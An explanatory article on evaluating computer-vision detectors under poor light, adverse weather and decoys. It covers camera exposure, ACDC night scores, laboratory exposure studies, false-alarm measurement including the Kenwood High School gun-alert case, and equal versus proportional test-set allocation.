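### How exposure hides or mimics a change in light

The brightness of a photograph depends on the camera as well as the scene. Three settings control it: the exposure time, the aperture (the size of the opening that admits light, written as an f-number) and the ISO value, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal (called gain on industrial cameras). In automatic mode, a camera adjusts these settings until the picture reaches a target brightness. A street at dusk can therefore look as bright as the same street at noon, but the longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and the amplification adds noise. A very short exposure gives a nearly black picture even in full sunlight.

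Automatic exposure can also produce settings that work poorly for a detector. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (Wu and Tsotsos, 2017) shows pictures taken at 50 and 200 lux, where the camera automatically set a long exposure and high gain. These settings raised the average brightness but washed out the area around the object and added noise. A detector failed on these pictures but found the object in others taken in the same light with different settings.

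When nobody measured the light, the stored camera settings allow an estimate. For f-number $N$, exposure time $t$ in seconds and ISO value $S$, the usual photographic rule is

$$E \approx 2.5\cdot\frac{N^2}{t}\cdot\frac{100}{S}\ \text{lux}$$

The rule for estimating light from camera settings assumes that the photographer exposed the picture correctly. For a picture taken at f/5.6, 1/60 of a second and ISO 400, it gives about 1,200 lux. With the same settings in a forest at 10 lux, the picture would come out almost black, but the rule would still give 1,200 lux.

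Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, used camera settings to estimate the light levels in the COCO detection dataset. About 59% of its training images came with these settings. Of those, 61% fell in the brightest group, above about 5,000 lux, 27% in a middle group and 12% in the dimmest, which reached up to 320 lux. The dimmest group includes ordinary lit rooms, so images from really dark places must be rarer still. A detector's overall score on COCO therefore mostly reflects its performance in good light. Even this rough estimate is impossible for most other datasets. Across 13 common datasets with 1.3 billion images in total, Kotseruba and Tsotsos could recover all three camera settings needed for only 3.3% of images.

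### ACDC: equal numbers of fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), a dataset of street scenes released in 2021, is the standard test of how driving models cope with bad conditions. It has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, with a label for every pixel. Collecting them took deliberate effort because existing datasets had few such images. The ACDC paper reports that only 1,346 of 10,000 labelled images in BDD100K, a large and varied driving dataset, showed any of the four conditions.

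Each of ACDC's four conditions has 400 training, 100 validation and 500 test images, except that night has 106 validation images. A model's test scores for night and rain are therefore computed from the same number of images. Night is a lighting condition and the other three are weather conditions, but ACDC has no separate group for rain at night. *BTSeg* (Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert, 2023) also tests on ACG, which includes such combinations and has 922 images drawn from four earlier datasets.

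The "correspondences" in the name are a second set of photographs. For each image, ACDC has another of the same place in clear conditions, which the builders matched by satellite position. Annotators used these pairs to label things that are hard to see:

1. They labelled the fog, night, rain or snow image as well as they could from that image alone.
2. They then consulted the clear image and filled in or corrected the labels, for example where darkness or snow had hidden the edge of a road.
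3. A separate mask records which regions were unclear in the bad image, so that researchers can score them differently.

Without the second step, many of the hardest regions would have no label. Scoring programs usually skip unlabelled pixels, so the night score would mainly cover the parts of the scene that people could still make out, and it would be too high.

The pairs match only roughly, because the camera was in a slightly different position and the traffic had changed. Künzel and colleagues wanted to align the pairs by computer for training, so they discarded the unsuitable ones. Of the 400 training pairs per condition, they kept 370 for rain, 346 for night, 319 for snow and 277 for fog. A person tracing a kerb can allow for the shifted view, but can't use a clear photograph from another day to label a pedestrian who appears only in the night image.

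### Night scores in 2021 and 2026

ACDC's main score is intersection over union, computed over pixels for each of 19 classes, such as road, car and person, and then averaged on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares results from the 2021 ACDC paper with those of two models from late 2026. "Clear" means that the only labelled street images used to train the model came from Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary daytime streets.

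| Model and year of result | Labelled street images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, 2021 | Clear | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RefineNet, 2021 | Clear | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SIFR, 2026 | Clear | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet, 2021 | ACDC, all four conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| LiDSeg, 2026 | ACDC, all four conditions | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

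Night was the hardest condition for all of these models. Training on ACDC tripled HRNet's night score, so unfamiliarity with the dark explains a large part of its failure, but not all of it. The trained model still scored about 11 points lower at night than its average for the other three conditions. Training on night images also carried over to the other conditions better than the reverse. The ACDC paper trained a separate copy of another model, DeepLabv3+, on each condition. The night copy averaged 54.6 on fog, rain and snow, while the copies trained on those conditions averaged 41.6 at night.

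Some of the remaining loss lies in regions that people can't make out either. The builders rescored the separately trained copies of DeepLabv3+, giving them full credit in the regions the mask marks as unclear. The night score rose from 59.2 to 67.1, while the rain score rose only from 73.5 to 75.0. This narrowed the gap between them from 14.3 points to 7.9, but night still scored lowest of the four conditions.

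The averages over 19 classes also don't show an exception that matters for detecting people. The same separately trained copies scored 67.4 for "person" at night but only 53.5 in fog, and their scores for cyclists and other riders were higher at night than in any other condition. The builders suggest that fog affects small objects most because it removes contrast from distant ones. Night lowered the scores for large, unlit things such as buildings, vegetation and sky. The score for trucks fell to 8.3 at night, compared with at least 61.7 in each of the other conditions. Trucks alone account for about 3 of the 12 points by which this model's night score trails the average of the others.

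Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) confirm in *LiDSeg* that night is still the hardest condition, and their model does not improve on HRNet's night score from five years earlier. This is partly because LiDSeg is a smaller model designed for fast processing on a vehicle, and its design suits weather better than darkness. It relies on the red, green and blue values of an image changing together, which Leta and colleagues found happens much more in fog, rain and snow than at night. Two larger models in their comparison have higher overall scores, 77.3 and 78.4 against LiDSeg's 75.1, and may well do better at night, but the comparison does not include separate night scores for them.

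Progress has been much greater for models that never train on labelled images of bad conditions. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) introduces SIFR, which builds on two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2. SIFR's night score is twice RefineNet's, but still 16 points below its own score in the next-worst condition.

The SIFR row may not be strictly comparable with the others. SIFR scores well above its rain result on fog, as LiDSeg does on ACDC's validation images, whereas LiDSeg scores higher on rain than on fog on the test images. At night, the versions of LiDSeg score between 54.9 and 56.0 on the 106 validation images, while the one in the table scores 64.6 on the 500 test images. This gap of about nine points is larger than the improvement most new methods report.

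### Measured light in the laboratory

ACDC's night images show different streets and traffic from its rain images, and its camera settings adjust automatically as the light fades. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the scene fixed and vary the lighting and camera settings separately.

In 2017, Wu and Tsotsos photographed five objects (a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a television monitor) at seven light levels, though they list only six, from 50 to 3,200 lux. At each level they used every combination of 8 exposure times and 8 gains, which makes 5 × 7 × 64 = 2,240 images. They then ran four object detectors of the time on the images and computed average precision for each combination of light level, exposure time and gain.

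At a given light level, each detector worked with only some of the camera settings, and the best settings differed between detectors. As the light increased, performance rose to a peak and then fell. In dim light, an older detector that relied on hand-designed edge features clearly beat the two that used neural networks, so the best detector depended on the light level.

Wu and Tsotsos used these results to control the camera. A light meter measures the scene's brightness, and a program looks up the settings that gave the best detection at that level. Compared with automatic exposure, this raised the mean average precision of the edge-based detector from 0.48 to as much as 0.60. Two other detectors also improved, but the fourth, R-CNN, reached 0.60 at best, compared with 0.61 under automatic exposure. Although there are 2,240 images in total, each score for one combination of light and settings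 is based on only five photographs, one of each object. At 800 lux, 13 of the 64 settings tied for the best score with the edge-based detector, and Wu and Tsotsos smoothed their tables to remove such noise.

SNAP has far more scenes but fewer light levels. Kotseruba and Tsotsos arranged 100 scenes on a grey cloth in a blacked-out room, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or laptops, and lit them at 1,000 and at 10 lux. Their camera had 18 exposure times, 7 ISO values and 5 apertures, which makes 630 combinations at each light level. They describe the dataset as having over 700 combinations. They discarded pictures that were more than 95% black or white, which left 37,558.

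The study covered 52 models: 23 classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. The images were sorted by exposure, measured in stops from the best setting. An image one stop underexposed received half the light it needed.

- Classifiers did best within about two stops of the best exposure. Beyond that they all got worse, and underexposure hurt them more than overexposure.
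- Detectors were more sensitive to exposure than classifiers, and overexposure hurt them more. Most of the loss came from objects they failed to recognise, while the boxes they did draw stayed fairly accurate.
- Large models with varied training data held up best. One version of CLIP still got over 70% right on pictures that were almost entirely black or white.
- Small changes mattered too. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of the scenes when the pictures looked essentially the same and only the camera settings differed.

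Kotseruba and Tsotsos also showed some of the images to 43 people, for a fifth of a second each. At the best exposure, people answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for the best vision-language model. On pictures more than three stops underexposed, people could only guess, and the models did better. On overexposed pictures, people beat nearly all the models. A picture that looks too dark to an annotator may therefore still contain enough information for a model to use, which is another reason not to define night by how an image looks.

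These results show the effect of exposure, not of light level. Kotseruba and Tsotsos pooled images taken at 1,000 and 10 lux whenever they had the same exposure relative to the best setting. Their figures therefore do not show how much performance drops when a correctly exposed scene changes from an overcast day to twilight, although someone could calculate this from their images.

### Training under one light and testing under many

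The laboratory studies described so far tested models already trained on other images. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, also controlled the light in the training images. (This Xiao is not the one behind ImageNet-9.) They trained classifiers to tell ten toy dogs apart, using two training sets of 15,000 images each. One set had 15 kinds of light, with five brightness levels in each of three colours, ranging from 180 to 3,500 lux. The other used only white light at about 1,000 lux. For the test set, the researchers varied the brightness continuously across the whole range.

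Six kinds of classifier were 98% to 99.7% accurate when trained on images taken under 15 kinds of light, but only 26% to 38% accurate when trained on images taken under one. Guessing would give 10%. The third row of the table gives the results after the researchers recoloured the single-light images to imitate the other 14 kinds. To do this, they photographed a grey card under each light, measured the ratios by which its red, green and blue values changed, and multiplied every pixel by those ratios.

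| Training images | Lowest accuracy among the six classifiers | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of real light | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| One kind of light | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| One kind, recoloured to imitate the rest | 82.5% | 94.4% |
| One kind, with tuned random colour changes | 82.1% | 95.1% |

Recolouring recovered more than four-fifths of the average loss. Most of the failure must therefore have come from the overall tint and brightness of the images, which a simple multiplication can copy, and the rest from things it can't, such as highlights and noise. The last row looks slightly better than it should because the researchers tried 200 versions of the colour changes for each classifier and chose among them by accuracy on the test set itself, a practice that Ultralytics warns against. Even with that advantage, recolouring did less well than real variety in the light.

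A drop of 66 points is far more than a search team should expect from a modern detector. These were small classifiers trained from scratch on ten objects, whereas models such as CLIP have seen millions of pictures in all kinds of light. The colour of the light changed along with its strength, so the study can't separate their effects. The training range went down only to 180 lux, which is much brighter than a forest at dusk.

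### What the street adds

In a controlled room, the objects, background and viewpoint stay the same, so researchers can attribute a change in the score to light or exposure. The room also provides conditions that are rare outside it, such as the same cup at 630 combinations of settings. However, the scenes are easy. SNAP's pictures show a few large objects on a plain cloth, whereas COCO's photographs are full of small and partly hidden ones. The light is also even, with no headlights shining into the lens and no lamp leaving half of an object in shadow.

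Motion is probably the most serious omission for anyone looking for people. By the exposure rule above, a camera at f/5.6 and ISO 400 needs about 1/50 of a second at 1,000 lux and about two seconds at 10 lux. A cup on a table stays sharp in both exposures, but a hiker walking at one metre per second moves 2 centimetres during the first and 2 metres during the second. Raising the ISO to 6,400, the highest in SNAP, shortens the second exposure to about an eighth of a second, but the hiker still moves 12 centimetres and the picture becomes much noisier. To keep this blur out of their images, Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose objects that can't move, but a drone, which is also moving, can't avoid it.

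## Decoys and false alarms

The comparisons of environments and lighting above mostly cover targets that a model missed or misnamed. The search team also needs to know how often its detector reports a person who isn't there, because each false report can send rescuers across a valley to look at a tree stump. The team puts decoys in its test set to measure how often this happens.

### What can draw a false detection

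Four kinds of test content can cause false alarms. Everyday look-alikes resemble the target by accident, as a stump or a dropped jacket can resemble a person. Deliberate imitations, such as mannequins and scarecrows, are made to resemble it. Distracting objects lie beside a real target, like a rucksack next to a resting hiker, and the detector may draw a separate box around them. Finally, a detector can report a person in a scene with no target, such as one containing only trees.

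| Content | How to collect it | How to label it | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday look-alikes | Place likely objects at the site, or search past false alarms | A box and a type, such as "stump" | Share of each type that draws a false detection |
| Deliberate imitations | Place them in the poses and light of real targets | A box and a type, such as "mannequin" | The same share, for each type of imitation |
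| Distracting objects beside a target | Photograph the target with and without the object | Separate boxes for target and object | False detections on the object, and any change in recall |
| Scenes with no target | Photograph the same places in the same light without a target | A "no target" tag | Share of images with a false detection, and false positives per image |

Past false alarms are an easy source of look-alikes, but they make the test harder for the detector that produced them than for other detectors. Critics of CounterAnimal, the animal dataset described above, raised the same objection. Some testers instead build a scene of look-alikes, as in the submunition test described below.

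Builders need to draw boxes around decoys as well as targets, because a program can attribute a false detection to a particular decoy only by checking that the two overlap. This matters most when a real target is also in the picture. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its small-drone detector still mistakes some birds for drones when they have a very similar shape and fly close to a real drone. A test that checked only whether the image contained a drone would mark the detector's answer as correct.

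A test set in which every image contains a target cannot measure false alarms properly. A model that answers "person" to every image would always be right. A detector can still draw extra boxes beside the targets, but these show only how it behaves in places where rescuers would want to go anyway, and most frames from a real search contain nobody. The driving benchmark WildDash, described below, also includes negative images.

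The search team's 18 cells have this weakness if every image contains a person. The team could fix it by splitting each cell of 50 images into 25 with a person and 25 without. It would then have 225 images with a decoy but no person, and 225 with neither.

### Replicas and computed patterns

A replica is a physical copy that stands in for the target, so detecting it counts as correct. Testers use replicas when the real target is dangerous or hard to arrange, as with live explosives or injured hikers. The same object can be a replica in one test and a decoy in another. A mannequin placed under a tree to represent a missing person is a replica, but a mannequin in a shop window is a decoy for a detector that counts pedestrians. The tag therefore has to record the object's role as well as what it is.

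Toy guns are harder to label. A school might want an alert for a realistic one, since nobody can tell from a camera picture that it is harmless, or it might count that alert as a mistake. The test's builders have to decide whether toy guns count as threats or decoys before they compute any scores, because the choice changes both recall and the false-alarm rate.

Decoys also differ from adversarial patterns, which an attacker computes to fool a particular model. Such a pattern, printed on a poster or a shirt, may look like coloured noise to a person but still make the model report an object or miss one. A stump looks like a crouching person to almost any observer, so a fixed set of stumps can test many detectors. An adversarial pattern may have little effect on other models, so a fixed set would mostly test whether a detector resembles the attacked one. Measuring resistance to attack requires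 computing new patterns for each model.

### How the share of targets changes precision

Precision depends on the test set's mix as well as on the detector. Suppose each image contains either one target or one decoy, and the detector draws at most one box. If a share $\pi$ of the images contain a target, the detector has recall $r$, and it raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the decoys, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

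The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm on 10% of decoys, over 100,000 images.

| Images with a target | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a balanced test set, nine in ten of its alarms are correct, but on a real search with one target per 1,000 images, about 111 of every 112 are wrong. To keep 90% precision in that search, it could raise a false alarm on only about one decoy in 10,000. The search team's 225 decoy images are too few to confirm such a rate, because even if the detector made no mistakes on them, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%.

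Some studies, such as *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), report the false discovery rate, which is the share of detections that are wrong. This rate is one minus precision, so it also depends on how common drones are in the test set and does not carry over to a site where they are rarer.

The false-alarm rate on each type of decoy does not depend on how many targets the test set contains, so a decoy test should report this rate for each type as well as precision. If a detector raises false alarms on 20% of stumps and 1% of mannequins, a test with equal numbers of each gives a combined rate of 10.5%, which is too low for a forest full of stumps and much too high for a shopping street. Users can then use the separate rates to work out the precision to expect from the mix of objects at their own site.

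### False persons in the forest

The November 2026 forest study *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* compared four detectors that look for whatever a text query names. To measure false alarms, it used 4,400 test images without a person. Of these, 4,220 show belongings such as clothes and bags on the ground, and 180 show neither people nor belongings. The query named "person" and five kinds of belongings, so a detector could label a jacket correctly, but a "person" box around it counted as a false alarm. The table gives results at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Average precision was calculated on the whole test set, which also includes more than 10,000 images from a dataset of people in forests.

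| Detector, before training on forest images | Average precision for "person" | False persons in 4,400 images | Images with a false person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 56.8 | 91,457 | 100% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3 | 2,642 | 43% |
| GroundingDINO | 57.8 | 1,467 | 27% |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 | 0 | 0% |

GLIP drew about 21 false person boxes per image and OWLv2 drew none, yet their average precision is nearly the same. Average precision depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Suppose one detector gives people a score of 0.8 and stumps 0.4, while another gives people 0.2 and stumps 0.1. Both rank people above stumps, so they have the same average precision. But at a threshold of 0.25, the first reports every stump and the second reports nothing.

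OWLv2 may have raised no false alarms partly because it detects so little. At a threshold of 0.5, it found none of the 20,895 people marked in the test images. At 0.25 it found at least one, but the study does not give its recall there. Without that figure, we can't tell whether OWLv2 separates people from jackets unusually well or just gives low scores to everything. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all four find the same share of people, then count their false alarms.

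About two-thirds of GroundingDINO's false alarms were on belongings, so look-alikes were its main problem. Only 6% of GLIP's were on belongings, and more than 80% touched no labelled object. Adding more jackets to GLIP's training images would therefore address few of its errors, whereas a higher threshold might remove many.

The query also had a large effect on false detections of people. GroundingDINO's rose from 1,467 with the full query, which also named belongings, to 3,977 when the query named only "person". Training on forest images with the full query cut them to about 300 on that query but raised them to about 5,170 on "person" alone. One possible explanation is that the model labels a jacket "person" when the query includes no better name. This can explain at most part of the effect, because naming the belongings removed about 25,000 of the trained GLIP's false detections, and only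 about 4,000 of those were on belongings. OWLv2 scores each name separately, and its results did not change with the query.

Naming more objects in the query can also make a detector miss real people. With the worst choice of extra names, the untrained OmDet-Turbo missed 6.8% of the people it had found at the same threshold with "person" alone. A team that compares such detectors on decoys should run the decoy test and measure recall with the query it will use in the field.

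### Fire, smoke and fog

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares two small YOLO models after matching them on the share of targets they find. The models were tested on D-Fire, a public dataset with 4,306 test images. Of these, 2,005 show neither fire nor smoke, though many show scenes that resemble them. Before matching, at a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv8n raised a false alarm on 2.4% of the images without fire or smoke and YOLOv5s on 2.9%, so YOLOv8n looks slightly better. But it also missed 4.3% of the images with fire or smoke, while YOLOv5s missed 2.3%.

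Sandireddy then chose a separate threshold for each model, aiming to miss at most 5% of the images with fire or smoke:

1. Take half of the test images that contain fire or smoke, which is about 1,150.
2. Score each image by its most confident box, and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score of the 57th image, so that only about 5% of the images fall below it.
4. Measure misses and false alarms on the other half of the test set, and repeat with 200 random splits.

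The thresholds were about 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s. At these settings both models missed just under 5% of fires, and the order reversed, with YOLOv5s giving fewer false alarms (1.4%) than YOLOv8n (2.3%). Tightening the target to 1% of fires missed raised these rates to 6.9% and 9.2%, because some fires are so small or faint that the threshold has to drop almost to zero to catch them.

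Even a 1.4% false alarm rate would be high in practice. A camera that takes one picture a minute takes 1,440 a day, and would raise about 20 false alarms if its pictures were as confusing as D-Fire's. Most cameras' pictures are probably easier, since D-Fire includes so many look-alikes.

A model can also meet an overall target while performing poorly on one group of images. Both models detected more than 99% of the images with fire and smoke together, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system most needs to detect the smoke-only group.

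Sandireddy found that YOLOv8n's most confident false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp. YOLOv5s also gave false alarms for street lights at night. D-Fire puts all such scenes into one category, so these examples suggest which look-alikes to test but not how often each one causes a false alarm.

In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the Global Wildfire Prevention Dataset, which puts 6,200 images of fog and "waterdogs" (natural phenomena shaped like smoke) in a separate class from 27,200 other images without fire. On the fog test, their system had a low false-alarm rate of 0.40% but a detection rate of only 77.9%. The system also used motion between frames, so its result is not comparable with those of single-image detectors.

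Video helps because a cloud or a lamp may fool a detector in one frame but not in the next. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, required a fire or smoke detection to persist over several frames and pass filters for confidence, size and colour. On 25 harmless clips, the share with a false alarm fell from 52% to 4%, and the system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. Only one clip accounts for the 4%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 20%.

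Their unfiltered detector raised false alarms on 19.4% of D-Fire's fire-free images, about seven times as many as Sandireddy's models at a threshold of 0.25. Sandireddy's models were trained on D-Fire's training images, which may explain much of the difference. Training on a dataset's look-alikes can lower the false-alarm rate, just as training on its places raises recall.

General models that answer questions about images tend instead to miss smoke. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 112 frames with wildfire smoke and 112 clear ones. The models found only 51% to 64% of the smoke and raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of the clear frames. Adding a reference frame for comparison raised recall to between 55% and 74%, but also raised the highest false-alarm rate to 6.0%. Two models had no false alarms with or without the reference frame, but only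 84 clear frames count towards these rates, so a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still fit that result. *SmokeBench* (2025) also scored smoke-free images separately, and found that models of this kind were unreliable on small plumes.

### Drones, birds and paragliders

Birds are the classic decoy for a drone detector. *SimD3* (2026), a dataset of computer-generated drone images, labels individual birds but not flocks. The labels let a tester compute the share of individual birds that the detector mistakes for drones. For flocks, the tester can count false drone detections per image but can't easily tell whether a false box lies on a bird or a cloud.

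*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) reports that a system for protecting birds of prey from wind turbines classified 98.2% of its test objects correctly, mistook non-birds for birds in 1.1% of cases, and mistook birds for something else in 0.7%. These figures add up to 100%, so the 1.1% is apparently a share of all the objects, including birds. If half the objects were birds, the false-alarm rate on non-birds would be 2.2%.

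Paragliders made that rate considerably worse. The test site was near an airfield, and from some angles a paraglider has the outline of a bird. A test set collected at a site without an airfield might have contained no paragliders, so the list of decoys has to come from the place where the system will be used.

### Guns and objects in the hand

The most useful gun dataset for testing with decoys includes both weapons and objects that people hold in a similar way. *Weapon Detection*, a web page from DaSCI, the Spanish research institute that built the dataset, lists six labelled objects: pistol, knife, banknote, purse, smartphone and card. Because each object has its own label, a tester can report separately how often a detector mistakes a phone for a weapon and how often it mistakes a banknote for one.

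Dumitru and Spînu merged this dataset with a second one to train a weapon detector. They removed the labels of the four harmless objects and kept the pictures as examples of "no weapon". This is a sensible way to train a detector, because it penalises every weapon box drawn on a phone, but without those labels their test set no longer separates phones from banknotes. They report a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, all but 444 of which contain a weapon. Precision would be far lower on school cameras, where almost no frame contains one.

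Other gun datasets have too few harmless images to measure false alarms well. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025) shows a detector mistaking an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns. Only 50 of the 9,500 images in its collection are listed as benign, enough to find such mistakes but too few to estimate how common they are for any one object.

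### The Kenwood High School alert

On 20 October 2025, a gun detection system called Omnilert raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) separates the detector's mistake from what people did afterwards:

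- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** School safety staff and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived.

The detector's error was the alert at 7:04. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the bag alone had not set it off. The report, as quoted in The Banner, attributed the perceived threat to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". The object stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, near the hip or pocket. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflective surface contributed and that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software estimated a 90% probability of a gun. The sun had set about 40 minutes before the alert, so the image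 combined a decoy with poor light.

A test for this fault would need images of people holding shiny objects at hip height, taken after dark from the angles of school cameras. That combination of conditions is one cell of a stratified test set. Photographs of crisp bags on a table would probably not have revealed the fault. Omnilert's monitoring staff also looked at the image and passed it on, so the object may have looked like a gun to people as well.

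The failures after 7:06 were human and procedural. The principal had not noticed the cancellation, and the inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to miss the message. Fifteen people had received the notification, though most had no role in deciding how to respond. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training staff twice a year, and that the district accepted this. A better detector would have prevented this alert, but the same failures could have followed the next false alarm.

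Allen is Black, and relatives believe race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software detects objects and does not factor in race. That is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a detector that does not factor in race can still make more mistakes for some people than others. For example, a dark object might be harder to tell from a darker hand at night. Testers could check this by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and comparing the false-alarm rates.

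The lawsuit, which Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews explains that the inspector general's figures do not quite show that. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police, but some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. If both figures describe the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags led to a justified call. Such a low share is expected when real guns are so rare, and it does not measure how often the detector mistakes a phone or a crisp bag for a gun, or how many guns it would miss.

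A second lawsuit alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. No court has yet established that it did. A higher confidence threshold would make alerts like Kenwood's rarer but misses like the alleged one at Antioch more likely.

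## Equal shares and the alternatives

The search team's test set has as many night images as day images, even if the team searches mostly by day. A test set that matched the real mix would have too few night images for the team to learn much about the detector's performance at night. With equal shares, the team learns about every condition, and it can still estimate overall performance by weighting each condition's result by how often the team searches in that condition.

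### 90 night images or 600

Suppose the team has the budget for 1,800 test images with one person in each. In deployment, it expects 80% of the people the detector should find to appear in daylight, 15% at dusk and 5% at night. These shares are the deployment weights. Suppose also that the detector's true recall is 95% by day, 85% at dusk and 70% at night. The team doesn't know these recall values and has to estimate them from the test.

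If the team samples in proportion to the deployment weights, it gets 1,440 day images, 270 dusk images and 90 night images. The usual measure of how far off an estimate may be is its 95% margin. For a recall of $p$ and $n$ independent images, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the team repeated the test many times with new images, about 95% of the estimates would fall within this margin of the true recall. With 90 night images the margin is 9.5 percentage points, so if the true night recall is 70%, the team could easily measure 62% or 78%. Equal shares provide 600 night images and cut the margin to 3.7 points, while the day margin rises slightly, from 1.1 points to 1.7. A proportional sample would need 12,000 images in total to include 600 night images.

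Equal shares also make it easier to compare conditions. The true gap between day and night is 25 points. The proportional test measures it with a margin of error of 9.5 points, and the equal-share test with a margin of 4.1 points.

### Recovering the overall figure

On the equal-share test, the detector finds about 83.3% of all the people, which is the plain mean of the three recalls. This figure would be right for a team that did a third of its searching at night. To get the figure for its own mix, the team multiplies each recall by its deployment weight $W_h$ and adds the results:

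$$0.80\times 0.95+0.15\times 0.85+0.05\times 0.70=0.9225$$

The expected recall in use is therefore 92.25%. A program can get the same result by weighting each day image by 2.4, each dusk image by 0.45 and each night image by 0.15. Each weight is the condition's share in use divided by its share of the test set.

The margin of the reweighted figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

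This comes to 1.2 points for the proportional test and 1.5 points for the equal-share test. The difference is small because the equal-share test still has 600 day images, and day recall accounts for most of the overall figure.

Teams with other mixes can also use the equal-share test. A second team that expects 20% of its targets by day, 20% at dusk and 60% at night would calculate an overall recall of 78%, with a margin of 2.3 points. The margin would be 5.7 points if it used the first team's proportional test, because most of its result would depend on 90 images.

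Wrong weights can cause a larger error than a small sample. If 15% of the people appear at night instead of 5%, and 70% appear by day, the expected recall drops by 2.5 points to 89.75%, a change larger than the margin of either test. The weights for recall also have to be shares of people, which may differ from shares of flying time. Weighting can't correct for a condition that the test leaves out, such as fog.

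Precision needs an extra step because it depends on how common targets are, as the decoy tests showed. The team has to reweight the correct detections and the false alarms separately before calculating precision.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) lists three standard ways to divide a test budget among strata: equal, proportional and Neyman allocation. The last bears the name of Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who described it in 1934, and gives the smallest possible margin on the overall figure. Each stratum gets images in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its results, which for recall is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

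$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

The standard deviation is largest when the detector finds half of the people and zero when it finds all or none of them. An image from a stratum where the detector nearly always succeeds adds little information, so Neyman allocation uses fewer day images and more dusk and night images.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it suits | How well will the detector do overall, with this mix? | How well does it do in each condition, and how do conditions differ? | The same overall question, with the smallest margin |
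| Day images | 1,440 | 600 | 1,251 |
| Dusk images | 270 | 600 | 384 |
| Night images | 90 | 600 | 165 |
| Margin on day recall | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Margin on dusk recall | 4.3 points | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Margin on night recall | 9.5 points | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Margin on overall recall | 1.20 points | 1.47 points | 1.16 points |

Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional sampling here, and it leaves the night figure much less certain than equal shares do. Equal shares still leave some conditions less certain than others. To get the same margin of 2.9 points in every condition, the team would need 222 day images, 596 dusk images and 982 night images.

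Neyman allocation also needs the standard deviations, which the team can't know before it tests. Estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong. If the pilot has five night images, the detector has a one-in-six chance of finding the person in all five. The estimated standard deviation for night is then zero, and the formula assigns no further images to night.

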